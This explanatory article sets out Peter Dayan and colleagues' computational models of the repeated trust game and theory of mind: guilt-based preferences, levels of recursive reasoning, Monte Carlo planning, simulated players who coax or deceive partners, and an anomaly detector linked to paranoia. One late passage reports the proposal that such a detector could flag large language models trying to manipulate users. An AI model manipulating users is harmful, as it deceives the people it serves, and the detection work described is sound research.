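# Peter Dayan's computational models of social exchange and theory of mind

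## The trust game and the preferences the models assume

Computational models of social exchange describe in equations how people decide what to give and what to keep when they deal repeatedly with someone whose motives they cannot see. They are one way to make "theory of mind", the capacity to work out what another person wants and believes, precise enough to test. Peter Dayan is a computational neuroscientist who helped found the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London and has been a director of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen since 2018, according to the Max Planck Society's *Curriculum Vitae*. The core of Dayan's work on social exchange is in two papers. *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games* (Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, 2008) sets out the model, and *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social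 Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) gives a way to compute it for players who look many rounds ahead.

### Ten rounds of sending and returning

Both papers model the multi-round trust game. Two people play ten rounds together, one always as the investor and the other always as the trustee. At the start of each round the experimenter gives the investor $20. The investor sends any whole-dollar part of it, from nothing to all of it, and the experimenter triples the sum on its way to the trustee, who then decides how much of the tripled money to send back. Nobody triples the return. The investor sees what came back, and the next round starts with a fresh $20. If the investor sends I and the trustee returns R, the round leaves them with:

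```
investor:  20 − I + R
trustee:   3I − R
```

Suppose the investor sends $15 and keeps $5. The trustee receives $45 and returns $30, so the investor ends the round with $35 and the trustee with $15. Returning $20 would have split the money evenly, leaving each with $25, so this trustee gave back $10 more than fairness required.

Every dollar the investor sends adds two dollars to the pair's total. If the investor always sends everything and the trustee always returns half, each has $300 after ten rounds. If the investor never sends anything, the investor ends with $200 and the trustee with nothing.

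Two players who cared only about their own money, and who each knew this of the other, would nevertheless end up with the second outcome. In round ten, the trustee has nothing to gain from returning money because no rounds remain, so he keeps whatever he receives. The investor can foresee this and sends nothing. Nothing that happens in round nine can therefore affect round ten, so the trustee has no reason to return anything in round nine, and the investor again sends nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Economists call the result a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

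People don't play this way, even when the game gives them no chance to build a reputation. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the original one-round game in 1995. They gave each player $10 and kept everyone's choices anonymous. Thirty of the 32 first movers sent money, and the average across all 32 was $5.16, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) pooled 162 repetitions of the experiment, with more than 23,000 participants. The ten-round version adds a history between the players. *Getting to Know You* (King-Casas and colleagues, 2005) found that one player's reciprocity strongly predicted how much the partner trusted them later.

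Reputation alone can't explain the cooperation in the longer game. A trustee who returns a lot early on can hope for larger investments later, but only if the investor thinks the trustee might really be the sort of person who returns money. If everyone were selfish and knew that everyone else was too, the backward argument would still hold. So the models must include some players who care about more than their own winnings, and the other players must be unsure who those are.

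### Envy, guilt and the value 0.5

Dayan and colleagues took the caring part from economics. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), kept the assumption that people maximise something and changed what that something is. In their account a player values money but subtracts a penalty when the two players end up unequal. With x for the amount each player receives, the two-player version is:

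```
U = x_own − envy × max(x_partner − x_own, 0)
          −  α   × max(x_own − x_partner, 0)
```

The envy penalty applies when a player has less than the partner, and the guilt penalty applies when the player has more. Hula and colleagues use α to control the guilt penalty, whereas the 2008 paper uses the same letter for envy. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as they mind being ahead, so envy is never smaller than guilt.

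The later trust-game models nevertheless drop envy and keep guilt. Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, justified this by noting that most investors send more than half of their $20 and that trustees most commonly split the money evenly, so envy seemed to have little influence on people's choices. Hula and colleagues kept the guilt-only form. The argument is reasonable for the majority but weaker for investors who send little, since a person who hates ending up behind has an obvious reason to hold money back. Without envy in the model, that caution has to be attributed to something else. Ray and colleagues had listed the investor's envy among the things a finer model would need.

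With guilt alone, returning one dollar in a single round costs the trustee 1 and makes the investor 1 richer, so the gap between them shrinks by 2 and the guilt penalty falls by 2α. The trustee's utility therefore changes by 2α − 1 for each dollar returned, as long as the trustee is still ahead. The trustee does best to keep everything if α is below 0.5, and to return money until the two are level if α is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, as Fehr and Schmidt note, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over.

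This explains the guilt values used in the two papers. Ray and colleagues gave their simulated trustees a guilt of either 0.3 or 0.7, one value on each side of the threshold, so that in the last round a trustee with 0.3 returns nothing and one with 0.7 splits fairly. They made the investors purely selfish to keep the analysis simple. Hula and colleagues gave both players a guilt of 0, 0.4 or 1, and called these types greedy, pragmatic and guilty. They had found that guilt above 0.5 produces much the same behaviour as a guilt of 1, and guilt below 0.3 much the same as none.

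A trustee with the middle value, α = 0.4, still loses by returning money in a single round, but only 20 cents' worth of utility per dollar returned, compared with the full dollar for a greedy trustee. A fairly small prospect of future gain is therefore enough to make returning money worthwhile.

Each dollar the investor sends costs the investor $1 and gives the trustee $3, so it narrows the gap between them by $4. If α exceeds 0.25, sending raises the investor's utility even if the investor expects nothing back. This holds up to $5, at which point both players have $15. An investor with a guilt of 0.4 therefore has a reason to send a little even in round ten, while a greedy investor does not.

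Fehr and Schmidt themselves noted a problem with a penalty that grows linearly with the gap. In the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give another, their formula allows only two outcomes, nothing or half. In one of the experiments they cite, about 60 percent of people gave something in between. They proposed a penalty that curves as the gap widens, which would allow intermediate gifts. The trust-game models kept the linear penalty, and the trustee's position in the last round is close to a dictator's. The models would therefore have the same problem if they did not also let players choose somewhat at random.

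As a further simplification, the penalties depend on where the money ends up and not on how it got there. Hula and colleagues assume that neither player's guilt parameter changes during the ten rounds, so an investor's stays the same even after the trustee cheats. Any apparent resentment in the model's play must therefore come from a changed opinion of the partner. Neither paper defends the formula as the true account of fairness. Hula and colleagues call it tractable and well established, and say that other explanations of even splits in the last round remain possible.

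### Hidden types and the value of an action

A player's guilt is private and, as is usual in game theory, is called the player's type. Each player knows their own type and holds a belief about their partner's, which is a probability for each possible value. In the 2015 model, both players start with a probability of one third on each of 0, 0.4 and 1, and they update these probabilities after every move they see. A guilty trustee is more likely than a greedy one to make a generous return, so a generous return shifts the investor's belief toward guilt.

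This makes the game a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard framework for making decisions over time when part of the situation is hidden. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. In a POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the state directly and acts on a belief about it formed from past observations. In the trust game, players can see the money but can infer their partner's guilt only from the partner's moves.

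To choose well, a player has to give each possible action a value that covers more than the present round. Hula and colleagues define it as follows, where h is the history of play so far:

```
Q(a, h) = R(a, h) + Σ_o P(o | h, a) × Σ_b π(b, h′) × Q(b, h′)
```

R(a, h) is the utility the player expects from action a in the current exchange, averaged over the partner's possible types. The rest of the action's value comes from future exchanges. For each reply o the partner might make, the player works out how likely it is and what the next choice b would be worth given the longer history h′, which includes a and o. That value includes the value of the choice after it, and so on, up to the end of the game or the player's planning horizon, the number of future rounds the player takes into account. Hula and colleagues apply no discount, so later rounds count as much as earlier ones.

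The symbol π stands for the probability of each choice, which comes from the softmax rule:

```
π(a, h) = exp(β × Q(a, h)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(b, h))
```

Under this rule, the player is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly value governs choice. When β is zero, the player chooses at random, and as β grows, the player comes closer to always taking the best action. Hula and colleagues mostly used β = 1/3. Value still has a substantial effect on choice at this setting, because the values β multiplies run to tens of dollars.

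In a single round with no future, guilt and softmax together affect how likely a trustee is to choose each return. In this example, the trustee has just received $45. To keep the computation manageable, Hula and colleagues let trustees choose among only five returns, from nothing to two thirds of what they hold. The table gives the utility of each return for each guilt type and, in brackets, the chance that the trustee picks it when β is 1/3.

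| Trustee returns | Trustee / investor end with | α = 0 | α = 0.4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $45 / $5 | 45 (92%) | 29 (48%) | 5 (<1%) |
| $7.50 | $37.50 / $12.50 | 37.5 (8%) | 27.5 (29%) | 12.5 (2%) |
| $15 | $30 / $20 | 30 (<1%) | 26 (18%) | 20 (28%) |
| $22.50 | $22.50 / $27.50 | 22.5 (<1%) | 22.5 (5%) | 22.5 (64%) |
| $30 | $15 / $35 | 15 (<1%) | 15 (<1%) | 15 (5%) |

The greedy trustee nearly always keeps everything, and the guilty one usually picks the return closest to an even split. The pragmatic trustee keeps everything only about half the time, because the alternatives are nearly as good. So the model does produce the in-between returns that the straight-line penalty rules out, but only through randomness in the trustee's choices. One round's behaviour isn't enough to distinguish a pragmatic trustee choosing a little randomly from a person who sincerely prefers to give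 back a modest share.

The last row is a poor choice for all three types, but the trustee chose it in the round worked through earlier. That round opens one of Ray and colleagues' simulated games, and its trustee had a guilt of only 0.3. Counting guilt alone, keeping the $45 would have been worth 33 to this trustee, and returning $30 was worth 15. The trustee gave up 18 to change the investor's mind. The investor had begun with even odds on the two possible guilt values, and after the $30 came back put about 75 percent on the higher one. Sending the full $20 now had the highest value for the investor. A trustee who then kept all $60 would get a utility of 42 from that round, far more than the 18 given up earlier. The later literature uses the term "coaxing" for returning more than the fair split to draw out larger investments.

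### A partner who is also thinking

The trustee in this example used the $30 to change what the investor believed, so to plan, the trustee needs a model of the investor's beliefs and how they respond to evidence, as well as a belief about the investor's guilt. An investor who understands this will be warier of early generosity. A trustee who expects this wariness will have to allow for it, and the investor can allow for that in turn. Each player's POMDP contains the partner's POMDP, which contains the first player's again, so the chain of beliefs about beliefs has no natural end.

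Game theory has had an answer to this since 1967, when John Harsanyi showed how to treat games in which players don't know each other's types. If all players start from the same prior probabilities over types, and all know this, know that the others know it, and so on, then at least one Bayes-Nash equilibrium exists: a set of strategies, one for each type of each player, in which everyone does the best they can given their beliefs and everyone else's strategy. Players in equilibrium don't have to work through beliefs about beliefs step by step, because their strategies and beliefs are already consistent with each other.

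Ray and colleagues gave two reasons for not using Bayes-Nash equilibrium. First, finding such an equilibrium is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method keeps computing time from growing very rapidly with the size of the game, and they judged it infeasible for a complex game of many rounds. Second, people don't seem to reason that way. In the "cognitive hierarchy" account of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, which draws on experiments with many other games, players take only about 1.5 steps of strategic thinking on average. In a May 2008 talk in Cambridge, *Modeling Behaviour in Economic Games using Game-Theoretic POMDPs*, Ray presented the model as more realistic and more tractable than Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

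The second reason seems stronger. NP-hardness concerns the worst case across all games, and a clever enough method might solve a trust game cut down to five actions and a few types. But a faster computer would not make an equilibrium a better description of people who never reach one. Hula and colleagues emphasized this second reason. Their interest was partly psychiatric, and they wanted to study the mismatches and limits that keep two people from reaching equilibrium within ten rounds. For example, two players may start with incompatible beliefs, which an equilibrium built on a shared prior rules out.

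Ray and colleagues instead cut the chain off after a few steps. They could cite a mathematical result that a finite hierarchy of beliefs can come arbitrarily close to the equilibrium of the infinite one, though Hula and colleagues noted that this holds only under certain conditions. Those conditions hardly matter for players who stop after one or two steps, since they need not be near that equilibrium.

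## How the models represent reasoning about another person's reasoning

The models need a player who doesn't think about the partner's thinking, so that the chain of reasoning ends. Hula and colleagues call this player level −1. A level −1 player treats the three guilt types as equally likely in every round, whatever the partner has done, and considers only the current exchange. Suppose a greedy level −1 investor considers sending $15 of its $20. Under the choice probabilities worked out earlier, a trustee of unknown type holding $45 returns about $9 on average, leaving the investor with $14. Keeping the $20 is better, and it stays better in every round because the investor never learns about the trustee.

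Each level above that adds one layer:

| Level | Assumes the partner is | Can therefore work out |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | any guilt type with equal probability, always | the best choice for this exchange |
| 0 | a level −1 player with a hidden guilt type | how guilty the partner is |
| 1 | a level-0 player, who is learning | what the partner believes about them, and how to change it |
| 2 | a level-1 player, who may be trying to change beliefs | whether a generous gesture is an attempt to win them over |

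A level-0 investor starts from the same estimate of $9 but revises it as the trustee returns money. An investor certain of facing a guilty trustee would send the same $15, expecting about $20 back.

These models are based on the interactive POMDP, a framework that Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005. It adds the partner's decision problem, including the partner's beliefs, to what is hidden from the player, so the player must update beliefs at every layer of reasoning.

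"Level 0" means different things in different theories. In Camerer, Ho and Chong's cognitive hierarchy, level-0 players have no real model of anyone, but Ray and colleagues point out that their own level-0 players build a simple model of the partner. The average of 1.5 steps of thinking from Camerer's work therefore doesn't correspond to level 1.5 in Dayan's models. Camerer's players also believe that others are spread over all the levels below their own, whereas a level-k player in Dayan's models assumes that the partner is at exactly level k−1.

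### Changing an investor's mind

The simulated game between two level-1 players illustrates the effect of the extra layer of reasoning. A low-guilt trustee returned $30 on an investment of $15, and the investor's belief that the trustee was cooperative rose from 0.5 to about 0.75. By Bayes' rule, the investor therefore judged such a return three times as likely from a cooperative trustee, with a guilt of 0.7, as from one with a guilt of 0.3.

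That judgement was sensible given what the investor assumed. A level-1 investor expects a level-0 trustee, who returns money only because they dislike being ahead. In Ray and colleagues' simulations, level-0 trustees with low guilt returned nothing in the first round. But this trustee was at level 1 and had a reason to return money that the investor's model left out.

The trustee kept updating an estimate of what the investor believed. The $15 investment had already moved that estimate toward 0.7, since a large investment suggests that the investor expects money back. In later rounds the trustee returned less and the investor stopped sending large sums, so the trustee tried being generous again in rounds 5 and 7. Ray and colleagues found this pattern typical of level-1 players. Between level-0 players, a very low return on a large investment led to a complete breakdown of trust.

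### How fast beliefs move

Ray and colleagues wrote the investor's learning as Bayes' rule. Hula and colleagues used an approximation that they carried over from Xiang and colleagues. Each player keeps a count for each guilt type, starting at 1, and after every move adds the probability that this type would have made that move:

```
count_i  ←  count_i + P(observed action | guilt type i)
belief_i  =  count_i / (sum of the counts)
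```

In an invented example, a guilty trustee would make a certain return with probability 0.6, a pragmatic one with probability 0.3 and a greedy one with probability 0.1. After one such return, the counts are 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1.

| Investor's belief | Guilty | Pragmatic | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one return, by counts | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.275 |
| After one return, exact Bayes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
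| After ten such returns, by counts | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| After ten such returns, exact Bayes | 0.999 | 0.001 | <0.001 |

Updating the belief with counts is slow, and the belief in guilt never passes 0.6, however often the trustee repeats this return. Exact Bayesian updating comes close to certainty within ten rounds.

With counts, the players also learn almost nothing from a surprising gesture, though a real person might find it the most telling thing in the game. If the return were ten times rarer for every type, with probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, exact Bayes would give the same answer as before because only the ratios matter. The counts would barely move the beliefs, to about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

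The jump from 0.5 to 0.75 in the 2008 example couldn't happen under this rule, because with two types and starting counts of 1, a single observation can raise a belief to two thirds at most. Players in the 2015 model therefore gain and lose trust in a partner more slowly. Hula and colleagues say this updating is why even their lower-level players don't cut their offers immediately after a few poor returns. Some of that patience presumably comes from the approximation, so the same players might react faster with exact Bayesian updating.

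### Why half the levels make no difference

Hula and colleagues also proved that investors in the trust game behave differently only at even levels, and trustees only at level 0 and the odd levels. This result was missing from the 2008 paper.

The proof starts with the level-0 trustee, who assumes that the investor is at level −1. A level −1 investor's next investment doesn't depend on what the trustee returns, so the trustee can't raise later investments by returning more now and has no reason to plan ahead. The trustee also has no reason to learn the investor's guilt, because it already has the money and can work out what each possible return is worth without that information. It therefore makes the best choice for the current round, as a level −1 trustee would.

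A level-0 investor assumes a level −1 trustee, and a level-1 investor assumes a level-0 trustee. Since those trustees behave identically, both investors make the same predictions and choices. A level-2 trustee, who assumes a level-1 investor, must therefore behave like a level-1 trustee, who assumes a level-0 investor. A level-3 investor must then behave like a level-2 investor, and the argument repeats at every higher level.

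The result holds only if the players take turns and the investor's move alone determines what the trustee has to divide. Hula and colleagues note that it also holds for the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses.

When Ray and colleagues tested their method on simulated players whose levels they knew, it classified nearly all the level-1 trustees with low guilt as level 2. They thought this happened because such trustees return large sums to coax the investor. Hula and colleagues later gave the simpler explanation that level-1 and level-2 trustees are identical, and that small numerical differences in the calculation produced the level-2 classifications.

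Another 2008 result is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Ray and colleagues reported that level-1 investors earned the most with a cooperative trustee and level-0 investors the least. If the two levels are equivalent, deeper thinking can't explain the difference in earnings. Hula and colleagues say the two papers share a formal framework, and they attribute some of the earlier differences between levels to the numerical approximation of beliefs. It seems safest not to rely on the 2008 comparisons between those levels.

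### What the players take for granted

The players in the 2015 paper infer only each other's guilt. Each assumes that the partner plans exactly as many rounds ahead as they do and is exactly one level below them. At most one of any two players can be right about the other's level. If the investor is at level 2 and the trustee at level 1, the investor is right, but the trustee wrongly assumes that the investor is at level 0. Hula and colleagues call this an important gap. Letting players infer each other's level or planning horizon would make the computation radically harder, and they thought that using a simpler game was more promising than finding further tricks for this one.

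*Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) models players who know each other's payoffs and infer each other's level of sophistication. Each player estimates the partner's level, up to some personal maximum, and then plays one level above the estimate.

They tested this with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters on a grid can corner a stag together for 20 points each or catch a rabbit alone for 10. Six volunteers each played 40 rounds with computer partners, one that mostly went for rabbits and one that pursued the stag. A model in which the volunteers kept revising their estimate of the partner's level of reasoning explained their choices better than a model with any fixed level. The most likely maximum level was 5.

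The figure of 5 is weak evidence that people think five levels deep. The more cooperative computer partner was at level 5, so the volunteers had nothing to gain from going above level 6. In a simpler simulated version of the game, all the levels from 4 upward led to nearly identical play. The comparison between revising and not revising is more convincing, though six people is a small sample.

In Yoshida and colleagues' model, players assume that their partner sticks to one strategy, which Yoshida and colleagues say is not enough to model deception. These players can learn how sophisticated a partner is, but they can't represent a partner who is learning about them. Dayan's players can deceive a partner because they can represent one who learns, but they have to guess the partner's level of sophistication.

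Yoshida and colleagues showed that selfish players who reason deeply can settle into the same behaviour as simple players with suitably unselfish preferences. The two types can be told apart only while play is still changing, because only the deep reasoners adjust to their partner. This matters for the trust game, where researchers estimate a player's guilt and level of reasoning from the same ten rounds. A trustee who returns half every time could be acting from guilt or from calculated self-interest, and probably only a change in behaviour would show which.

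Hula and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a hierarchy of levels to a long list of possible partners, such as one who always splits evenly and one who starts generously and then keeps everything. They concede that a player could use such a list in principle. However, brain imaging had found differences between people whom the model placed at high and low levels. Levels also let the modeller specify only simple things, such as guilt and planning, at the bottom of the hierarchy. Complicated behaviour such as coaxing then follows from these, along with a psychological explanation for it.

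The second reason is better. The imaging suggests that the classification picks up something real about people, but researchers could also look for brain activity that matches a list of types.

### Facing a deeper reasoner

A level-k player considers only partners at level k−1. A partner at level k+1 would have a model of that player. To represent such a partner, the player would need a complete model of themselves, including their beliefs about the partner, and those beliefs would have to include the same model again. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) treat this as a logical limit, which faster computing wouldn't remove. More evidence doesn't help either, because Bayesian learning only shifts probability among the explanations a player already has.

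Nitay Alon wrote a doctoral thesis on this problem under Dayan and the computer scientist Jeffrey Rosenschein. Its simulations use a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The senders are at levels −1 and 1 and the receivers at levels 0 and 2, and each player has a minimum acceptable share instead of a guilt parameter.

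Some level −1 senders make random offers. Others start near zero, then offer more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. A level-0 receiver quickly learns which kind of sender it faces. It refuses the second kind until the offers stop improving, but accepts any offer from a random sender, because refusing would not raise later offers.

A level-1 sender can exploit how the receiver interprets offers. The sender opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargaining sender would almost never make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then offers very little. A random sender is as likely to produce a string of low offers as any other string, so the receiver can't detect the deception from the offers. In the 2026 simulations, the sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

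### Thinking too deeply

A level-2 receiver accounts for this trick and does better against it. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when such a receiver meets a partner who isn't trying to trick it.

The level-2 receiver takes about five rounds to conclude that a random sender really is random, compared with two for a level-0 receiver, because the offers might be a disguise. The receiver does much worse against a simple bargaining sender. It can imagine only a level-1 sender or a random one, and opening offers near zero don't fit what it expects from a level-1 sender, so it decides the offers are random and accepts most of them. The sender raises an offer only after a refusal, so it keeps offering almost nothing, and the receiver never learns that refusing offers would have raised them.

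Alon and colleagues propose that paranoia may come from too much strategic reasoning about simple behaviour, whereas many earlier theories attributed it to a deficit in theory of mind. They give the example of a friend who doesn't wave back in the street. The friend may not have seen you, but you could conclude that the friend ignored you, or even followed you there to ignore you.

The simulations fit this idea only in part. The delay with a random sender looks like suspicion, but the bigger loss comes from treating a partner who would have responded to pressure as one who wouldn't, which the paper describes as a form of helplessness. When the simulated players' choices were much noisier, the level-2 receiver attributed random offers to a harmless, erratic sender, so unpredictability alone didn't produce the suspicion.

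The study had no human participants, but Alon and colleagues propose an experiment in which people play computer senders of different levels. They predict that people high in paranoia will reason too deeply about simple senders, yet do as well as anyone else against deceptive ones. They also suggest fixing the model by letting a player consider all the lower levels at once, as Camerer's players do, though this would take more computation.

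### Noticing that something is wrong

In the 2026 paper, Alon and colleagues look for a way to protect the shallower player without adding levels. A level-0 receiver can't understand a level-1 sender, but might still notice that the sender isn't behaving like anyone in the receiver's model. Building on an earlier model of irritation in the trust game, they add an anomaly detector and a fallback policy to the interactive POMDP, and call the result the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph).

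The detector makes two checks for each type of sender the receiver can imagine:

- **Typical behaviour.** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well and varied ones don't. If the real sequence compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones, it fails.
- **Expected reward.** The receiver simulates how much money they should have made by now with that type. If the real total falls outside the usual range, it fails.

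A type that fails either check is ruled out for the rest of the game. Once no types are left, the receiver stops modeling the sender and refuses every further offer. This costs the receiver money too, but a level-1 sender can simulate the receiver, foresee the refusals and adjust to avoid them. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player with no types left instead acts as if the opponent will do the most harmful thing possible.

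The detector restrained the senders. They still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and make enough good ones to keep the receiver's total plausible. With one setting of the detector, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean that the receiver earns more. The best settings doubled the receiver's average from 0.1 to about 0.2 per round against a sender willing to settle for a small share. But when the sender insisted on keeping at least half, nearly every setting left the receiver with less than 0.1, because the receiver began refusing so early. The refusals are meant to deter the sender, who also lost heavily, but the receiver would have earned more in that game by being fooled.

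False alarms are the larger problem. The detector wrongly rejected a genuinely random sender just under half the time with the most lenient settings, and almost always with strict ones. It reacts to anything unexpected, including a partner who is more generous than the receiver's model allows. Alon and colleagues accept that it is too aggressive, and suggest that an oversensitive detector could be a second route to paranoia, one that requires no deep reasoning. The detector would also miss a deceiver who imitates an honest partner closely enough.

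They suggest that a similar check on the output of large language models could flag attempts to manipulate users. Alon said in the AIhub interview *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026) that it would be good for such models to have some theory of mind, but not too much.

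## How the models plan ahead, and what longer planning changes

A trustee who returns $30 in round one to attract a bigger investment in round two has to plan only one round ahead, but one who wants to maintain the investor's trust until round eight and then keep the money has to plan much further. Although a longer planning horizon, P, is easy to specify in the model, computing the resulting choices is very hard.

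### Why looking ahead is expensive

With five possible investments and five possible returns, a round can go 21 ways, since an investment of zero leaves the trustee with nothing to return. Two rounds can go 441 ways, four rounds about 194,000, and the whole game about 17 trillion.

Accounting for the partner's planning multiplies the computation. A level-2 investor must solve the planning problem of a level-1 trustee for each of the three guilt types. Each of those trustees must solve the planning problem of a level-0 investor, again for three guilt types. This happens at every point in the tree.

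Ray and colleagues expanded the tree in full for three stages ahead of the current move. From the fourth stage to the end of the game, they used a particle filter, which represents a belief by a set of sampled possibilities and follows only those. They checked the results against Gambit, a game theory software package, on trust games of one and two rounds. These games end before the sampling begins, so the check provides little evidence about the accuracy of the sampled part.

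Hula and colleagues describe the earlier work as planning just two rounds of a ten-round game. That is true of Xiang and colleagues, whose players add up utility over the current round and the next, which they acknowledge is a simplification. But the method Ray and colleagues describe plans to the last round. Their worked example is consistent with either, because a trustee who returns $30 on the opening investment can already profit in round two.

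### Sampling futures instead of listing them

The 2015 method adapts POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), an algorithm for a single decision-maker in an uncertain environment. Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* introduced it. POMCP simulates many random futures and concentrates on the promising ones, so it doesn't have to list every possibility. Silver and Veness's tests included a game of Battleship with about 10^18 possible states.

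For each decision in the trust game, the program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a guilt type for the partner from the player's current beliefs, and treat it as the truth until this run ends.
2. Play forward from the present. At any history that an earlier run has visited, choose the player's action using its average value so far, plus a bonus for actions that few runs have tried. The simulated partner replies as a partner of that type would.
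3. At the first history that no run has visited, add it to the tree and make a rough estimate of its value with a "rollout". The player acts as a level −1 player until the planning horizon, usually taking the best action for the current exchange and occasionally a random one.
4. Use the utility collected in the run to update the average value of each action chosen in step 2.

Hula and colleagues write the score in step 2 and the update in step 4 as:

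```
score(a, h)  =  Q(a, h) + c × √( log N(h) / N(h, a) )
Q(a, h)      ←  Q(a, h) + ( R − Q(a, h) ) / N(h, a)
```

N(h) is the number of runs that have passed through history h, and N(h, a) is the number that continued from there with action a. R is the utility collected from that point on in the latest run, and c sets the size of the bonus. Hula and colleagues used c = 25. Suppose 100 runs have passed through a history. An action tried in 60 of them gets a bonus of about 7, and one tried in only five gets about 24, so the search picks the less-tried action over the other unless its average utility is much lower. If an action averaged 50 over four runs and the fifth yields 70, the average rises to 54.

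Drawing the partner's type once, at the start of each run, saves a lot of computation. The program doesn't have to revise the player's beliefs at every step, because the mix of types among the runs that reach a history already reflects the evidence in it. For example, generous histories come up more often in runs with a guilty partner. The saving is smaller in the trust game than in Battleship, because the partner is learning and the program still has to update the partner's beliefs as the simulated game goes on.

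Silver and Veness always take the action with the highest score, and they proved that with enough runs the estimated values converge on those of the best possible play. Hula and colleagues instead apply the softmax rule to the scores, so the value of an action in the current round depends on players choosing somewhat randomly in later rounds. The original proof doesn't directly cover this version, which makes the numerical tests of convergence more important.

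In a preliminary search before the main runs, a player above level 0 also tries out constant strategies, such as always returning half. Without this step, the search could settle on a fairly good opening move because it had hardly tried a better one.

### When the order of events doesn't matter

Hula and colleagues proved that a level-0 player's action values depend on which exchanges have happened, but not on their order. A level-0 investor assumes a level −1 trustee, who treats every round alike. A given return is therefore equally good evidence of the trustee's guilt in round one and in round six, so the investor's counts for each guilt type don't depend on the order of the exchanges.

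This lets branches of the tree merge. Seven rounds of exchanges can unfold in about 1.8 billion ways, but only about 890,000 if their order is ignored. The program can calculate level-0 values exactly or look them up in a precomputed table. Because level-0 trustees have no reason to plan, the program needs the computationally demanding search only for trustees at level 1 and above and investors at level 2 and above.

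The shortcut fails at those higher levels because a level-1 trustee faces an investor whose beliefs change. The trustee can learn more about the investor's guilt from a $20 investment right after a betrayal than from the same investment after a generous return.

It also exposes a weakness in the level-0 investor. This investor is easy to exploit because it rates a trustee who was generous for five rounds and then kept everything for two no lower than one who started badly and reformed.

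### Settings and running time

The simulations use planning horizons (P) of 0, 2 and 7. Hula and colleagues use P = 2 to represent horizons of one to three rounds and P = 7 to represent four to nine. They compared P = 7 with P = 9 in a pair of pragmatic players at the highest levels they modelled, and found no significant difference in any round. The shorter horizon halved the computing time, cutting 100 seconds from the investor's opening move alone.

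To see how many runs the method needs, they calculated the opening move of 120 simulated level-2 investors and compared the results with a million-run calculation. With 25,000 runs, the probability of each opening investment came within about 0.1 of its final value, even at P = 9. Calculations with up to that many runs took less than two minutes. At P = 2 with 10,000 runs, the new method was about 200 times faster than the old one, which worked through a grid of possible histories.

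An error of 0.1 in a probability should largely average out across many simulated games, but it could matter when a researcher estimates one person's characteristics from only ten choices.

### What far-sighted players do

Hula and colleagues simulated 60 games for each pairing of investor and trustee, 8,100 games in all. Two guilty players cooperated whether their planning horizon was P = 2 or P = 7, but the P = 7 pairs built up to large investments sooner and earned significantly more. The far-sighted investors never quite ruled out that the trustee was pragmatic rather than guilty, and they tended to cut their investments shortly before the end of the game.

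The horizon matters more when the trustee really is pragmatic. In these four pairings, a guilty investor meets a level-1 trustee with a guilt of 0.4:

| Investor | Trustee's horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, P = 7 | P = 7 | Believes the trustee is guilty until almost the end, and keeps investing |
| Level 2, P = 7 | P = 7 | Stays unsure, and cuts investments soon after the trustee turns greedy |
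| Level 0, P = 2 | P = 2 | Develops much less trust, because the trustee exploits too early |
| Level 2, P = 2 | P = 7 | Is exploited for almost the whole game |

An invented example shows why the trustee's horizon has this effect. Keeping all of a $60 pot gives a pragmatic trustee 6 more utility than returning half. Suppose the investor's disappointment then lowers the trustee's utility by 2 in every later round. In round one, a trustee who plans two rounds ahead (P = 2) foresees a loss of 4 and keeps the money, while one who plans seven rounds ahead (P = 7) foresees a loss of 14 and returns half. By round eight only two rounds remain, so the far-sighted trustee also foresees a loss of 4 and starts to exploit the investor. The two trustees have the same preferences, but the one with the longer horizon coaxes the investor for most of the game before turning greedy.

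The level-2 investor in the last row can, in principle, see through a level-1 trustee's coaxing. But an investor with P = 2 assumes that the trustee also has P = 2 and expects a pragmatic trustee to turn greedy quickly. A trustee who stays generous for several rounds therefore probably looks guilty rather than pragmatic. The investor understands how the trustee thinks but underestimates how far ahead the trustee plans. Hula and colleagues conclude that insufficient planning can waste the advantage of sophisticated thinking about others.

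A trustee can also coax an investor for honest reasons. A guilty level-1 trustee returned far more to a pragmatic level-0 investor than a guilty level-0 trustee would have, and so drew the investor into cooperating.

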